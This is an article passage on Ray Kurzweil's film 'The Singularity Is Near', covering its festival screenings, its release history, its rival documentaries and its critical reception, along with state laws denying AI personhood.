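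Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). The bill seems to have stalled, since LegiList's *HB 3546* lists no action after 21 April. In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

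Such laws are weak evidence about machine minds. Rost finds that several states copied the same list of excluded entities, which groups AI with weather and astronomical objects, and that none of the laws has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. He would let legislators keep the ban for now but make them reconsider it, for instance after ten years. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that states that deny personhood to AI have granted it to embryos. Supporters of embryo personhood appeal to what an embryo may become, and Kurzweil could make the same argument for software. Legislators have good reason to stop companies from blaming their programs for accidents, but they can do that without permanently ruling on what a program might feel.

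### The doubters

Reviewers differ on how many of the film's interviewees disagree with its argument. h+ Magazine names Bill McKibben, Bill Joy and Kapor as doubters, while the technology site Singularity Hub names only McKibben. The reviewers may have defined doubt differently. Kapor has bet against Kurzweil's timetable, while Joy and McKibben object to the technologies themselves, Joy because he believes they could be enormously powerful.

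Kurzweil's standard reply is that sceptics think linearly and expect the coming decades to bring no more change than the last ones did. Experts do make this mistake. Kean recalls that in 2014 the MIT cognitive scientist Tomaso Poggio predicted that computers would not be able to interpret images for at least twenty years, and Google released a program that did so a month later. The reply has some force against Kapor but none against Joy or McKibben, because faster progress would only bring what they fear sooner. The film has perhaps three dissenters among its nineteen guests, and it needed to answer each of them separately.

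The film also needed someone to discuss money and power. In a review from about 2017, Moria's reviewer asks why companies would share life extension with people who cannot pay, when many Americans could not afford basic health insurance. The reviewer predicts that software firms would lock their machines to their own products, and that governments and advertisers, who already collected private messages, would use neural implants to monitor thoughts. Faster computers would not solve these problems. The concern about proprietary technology seems especially relevant now that Anthropic itself says the world cannot see what is going on inside AI laboratories. The reviewer also doubted that politicians who campaigned against gay marriage would readily grant rights to a machine, and the vote in Oklahoma suggests that this doubt was justified.

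## How was the film released, and what did reviewers make of it?

The film was due in cinemas by the end of 2009, but its first audience saw it on 16 April 2010, at the Sonoma film festival in California. A computer crash had delayed it, and the version shown at Sonoma was still somewhat unfinished. Copies did not go on sale until more than two years later.

### Festivals and a night in New York

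The Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Is Near premieres at Breckenridge Festival of Film* (2010) announced the "world premiere" for Saturday 12 June at the thirtieth Breckenridge festival in Colorado, followed by a discussion with Kurzweil, so the makers didn't count Sonoma as the premiere. The film won the festival's award for best special effects and came second in the audience vote. A viewer who wrote about the Breckenridge screening on Rotten Tomatoes in May 2011 described a "pre final form" and said the film had yet to come out, so the version that won the award may differ from the one that later went on sale.

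The New York screening was more like a conference session than a film opening. The World Technology Network, which ran a yearly summit for innovators in science and technology, organised it with Time magazine at the Time & Life Building. Moira Gunn, host of the radio programme *Tech Nation*, was to moderate a question session with Kurzweil. Advance tickets cost $35, rising to $55 after 20 June, and buyers could put the price towards registration for the autumn summit, according to The Kurzweil Library's *The World Technology Network and Time magazine presents the New York premiere*. At those prices, most of the audience probably already followed technology.

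The announcements give the date of the screening as Thursday 24 June. Singularity Hub's report, dated 7 July, says it took place "last Thursday", which would be 1 July. The organisers may have postponed it by a week, but more likely the reviewer wrote the piece within a few days of the screening and the site published it later.

The film then played at the Woodstock Film Festival in New York State on 30 September and 3 October, and also at the Warsaw festival. A local newspaper, the Times Herald-Record, previewed the Woodstock screenings in *Woodstock Film Festival entry probes artificial intelligence* (Medenbach, 2010). The summary of the article that survives on Kurzweil's site gives no opinion of the film. It quotes Kurzweil as saying that an AI could learn as a human does, because the brain gains much of its ability by interacting with its surroundings.

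The film finally went on sale on 23 July 2012, from $14.95 and only through its own online shop.

### Conflicting release dates

Film databases give different release dates for the film. Rotten Tomatoes dates it to 2009 and lists a streaming release on 22 May 2017. Moviefone lists a cinema release on 20 July 2012. Another database gives 26 August 2010, which matches none of the known screenings. A database entry usually has one main release date, and this film had several candidates: an unfinished festival showing, an official premiere and a sale two years later.

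Moviefone's date is the only sign of an ordinary cinema run. It fell on a Friday, when new films usually open in American cinemas, but it was also three days before the film went on sale. Someone may have recorded the sale as a cinema release and got the day slightly wrong. In her New Scientist review at the start of August 2012, Adee wrote that readers could buy or download the film online, and she didn't mention cinemas. She probably would have if it had opened across the country less than two weeks earlier.

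The film is now hard to find online. The Irish site entertainment.ie has no streaming links for it, and the Indian site 91mobiles lists no way to stream, rent or buy it in India. Moviefone's where-to-watch page lists no services, and neither does Rotten Tomatoes, although it gives a streaming release date. None of these sites would list second-hand discs.

### Two rival documentaries

While Kurzweil's film waited for a release, Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man*, another documentary based on the same book, premiered at the Tribeca festival in 2009. It is an 84-minute portrait of Kurzweil. Felicia Ptolemy writes in *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man* that the film-makers licensed the rights to the book, followed Kurzweil for two years through more than 25 cities, and interviewed over 70 other people. Kurzweil had no creative input and did not see the film until two weeks before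 the premiere.

Distributors admired *Transcendent Man* but would not buy it, because the financial crisis had left Hollywood short of money. Kurzweil was trying to finish and place his own film at about the same time, so he may have met similar refusals. The Ptolemys distributed *Transcendent Man* themselves, renting venues and touring New York, San Jose, Los Angeles, Washington, Boston, San Francisco and London. On 1 March 2011, during the tour, they released the film on iTunes, on cable video on demand and through their own website. The DVD went on sale in shops, including Walmart and Target, on 24 May.

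Felicia Ptolemy says her own film spent 13 weeks as the second most popular documentary on iTunes. She also says that in August a live discussion of its ideas, broadcast from Lincoln Center in New York, was shown in more than 500 cinemas in 49 states. She doesn't say how much the film earned, but it was much easier to buy than Kurzweil's, which was never released in shops.

Kurzweil did much of the promotion for *Transcendent Man*, someone else's film about his ideas. He spoke at every stop on the tour, answered questions after each screening and appeared on late-night television. This took up much of 2011, when his own film was unavailable. By July 2012, many of the people most likely to buy *The Singularity Is Near* had probably already seen *Transcendent Man*.

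Kurzweil's film was also easy to confuse with *Transcendent Man*. The Breckenridge announcement and Apple TV's listing for *Transcendent Man* use almost the same words to promise an end to ageing, illness, hunger, poverty and death. One enthusiastic review on the Rotten Tomatoes page for Kurzweil's film dates from March 2011, the month *Transcendent Man* came out. The reviewer may have seen Kurzweil's film at a festival, or may have watched *Transcendent Man* instead.

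Reason's *Briefly Noted* complained that *Transcendent Man* explains Kurzweil's psychology at the expense of how the inventions would work. It described the film's personal material, including Kurzweil's heart problems, his 200 vitamin pills a day and the early death of his father. Scientific American was more positive about the film as an introduction and praised its choice of images and sound bites. Kurzweil's own film, *The Singularity Is Near*, is closer to what Reason asked for, since its interviews deal mainly with the technologies and their consequences.

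The other rival, Doug Wolens's *The Singularity*, came out on 1 November 2012, about three months after Kurzweil's film went on sale. It runs 75 minutes and has no fictional story. Fight Aging!'s *A Review of "The Singularity"* (2012) quotes a reviewer who says the film captures the argument between the two sides by cutting their interviews together. Fight Aging! campaigns for longer lives, so it has some sympathy with Kurzweil's side. The publicity in Prime Video's *The Singularity* also presents the film as a debate, starting from the question of what kind of humans people want to become.

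Kurzweil, Bill McKibben and Richard Clarke, the former counterterrorism chief, appear in both Kurzweil's film and Wolens's *The Singularity*. Cassady, who reviewed *The Singularity* for the library magazine Video Librarian, calls McKibben the "true anti-Kurzweil". McKibben says in Wolens's film that people who want to re-engineer humanity are immature and driven by fear of death, and that science-fiction writers have explored the consequences better than anyone else. Cassady recommends Wolens's film and suggests pairing it with *Transcendent Man*, which he calls excellent.

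Wolens sold libraries and schools a $295 edition that included public screening rights and a 56-minute cut. According to JustWatch's *The Singularity*, viewers can still rent or buy the film from Apple and Amazon. That makes Wolens's film more practical than Kurzweil's for a teacher who wants a class to hear both sides.

### Who reviewed it

Few professional critics reviewed Kurzweil's film. Rotten Tomatoes has no critics' reviews of it and fewer than 50 audience ratings, of which 80% are favourable. Its Moviefone score is 68 out of 100, from six users. A web search found no scholarly studies of it. *Transcendent Man*, which was better distributed, has only one critic's review on Rotten Tomatoes, but more than 500 audience ratings, 83% of them favourable.

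Several of the people who reviewed the film already shared Kurzweil's interests. R. U. Sirius reviewed it for h+ Magazine, which covered human enhancement technologies and had published his interview with Kurzweil in 2009. Peniel Dimberu wrote for Singularity Hub, a site named after the idea the film promotes. Phil Bowermaster, who compared the film to *What the Bleep Do We Know!?*, is a futurist. The Foresight Institute, which shared part of Sirius's review with its readers, was hardly neutral, since Eric Drexler, one of the film's interviewees, had co-founded it.

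These writers knew the subject well, and their shared interests don't make them wrong, but they were poorly placed to judge whether the film would persuade people without those interests. Sirius, for instance, is content that the film's doubters "(at least)" let viewers know that not everyone agrees, whereas a sceptical reviewer would probably have wanted the doubters to do more.

The Sonoma News, which had no obvious stake in the subject, disliked the film. The only source for its review here is Singularity Hub, which was friendlier to Kurzweil. The newspaper's critic had seen the unfinished version, so some of the faults may have been fixed by the time the film went on sale.

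Adee's review is more useful because she wrote about the version on sale, and for an established science magazine. She was skeptical, comparing the singularity to a religion with its own rapture and arguing that new technologies, once the excitement dies down, "simply amplify our human traits". Moria's review, which the site dates to 4 April 2017, is by a critic of science fiction and horror who questioned the film's forecasts and also judged it as a film, giving it two stars.

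### A good introduction?

The film's supporters and critics came closest to agreeing that it was useful to beginners. Adee thought newcomers would find it a "fascinating and convincing entry point", but that people who knew the subject would learn little. In August 2012, a viewer on Rotten Tomatoes called it an excellent primer and urged people who want to prevent the singularity to watch it.

Adee praised the film, but she also thought it exaggerated what medicine and nanotechnology had achieved. Beginners are the least able to notice this, so a convincing film may leave them more confident than they should be. The Rotten Tomatoes review from March 2011 defines the singularity as a time when learning becomes instantaneous, which Kurzweil doesn't claim. If its author really had seen Kurzweil's film, the review shows how an introduction can leave a viewer with the wrong idea.

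### Ramona on screen

Opinions of the story scenes varied more. The Breckenridge viewer went because Anthony Waller directed the film, and didn't know Kurzweil's work. The viewer called Perrette's casting "inspired", kept talking about the film afterwards and ordered two of Kurzweil's books. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the fiction could attract someone whom a lecture on computing would not.

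One viewer recommended the film as a primer but found it cheesy much of the time. Moria's critic wrote that it "collapses into the ridiculously precious" when Tony Robbins coaches Ramona and she discovers that she loves Kurzweil.

Moria's critic thought Kurzweil's many roles, on screen and off, pushed the film slightly towards "a self-congratulatory puff-piece". He also saw Ramona as a large piece of wish fulfilment on Kurzweil's part, and thought a character invented for the film would have worked better. This seems fair, since Kurzweil could have shown a machine learning to feel without making himself the person it loves.

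*Singularity Schtick*, a hostile post on Scientific American's former blog network, makes a similar charge against *Transcendent Man*, calling it a "vanity documentary" that Kurzweil made, although he had no control over it. The description fits *The Singularity Is Near* better, but the post mentions that film only to note that Dershowitz and Robbins are in it. It lists them among Kurzweil's prominent admirers and associates. The author's reply, which also applies to the film's celebrity cast, is that intelligent, successful people believe all sorts of things. He writes that he knows accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible.

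### One film or two?

The reviewers also disagreed about whether to keep the interviews or Ramona's story. Moria's critic liked the big ideas but not their presentation, and would have preferred Ramona's story as a separate work of science fiction. The viewer who wanted a primer valued the interviews and tolerated Ramona. Adee described the story as equal parts *Pinocchio*, Michael Crichton horror and TED talk.

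The mix of documentary and drama also made the film difficult to describe to customers, and the descriptions on Rotten Tomatoes and Moviefone each leave out about half of it. Rotten Tomatoes lists it as action, drama and fantasy, and summarizes it in one sentence as the story of an inventor who uses his "Pinocchio-like invention" to save the world from microscopic robots. Moviefone calls it a documentary and describes Kurzweil's view of the coming age, without mentioning Ramona.
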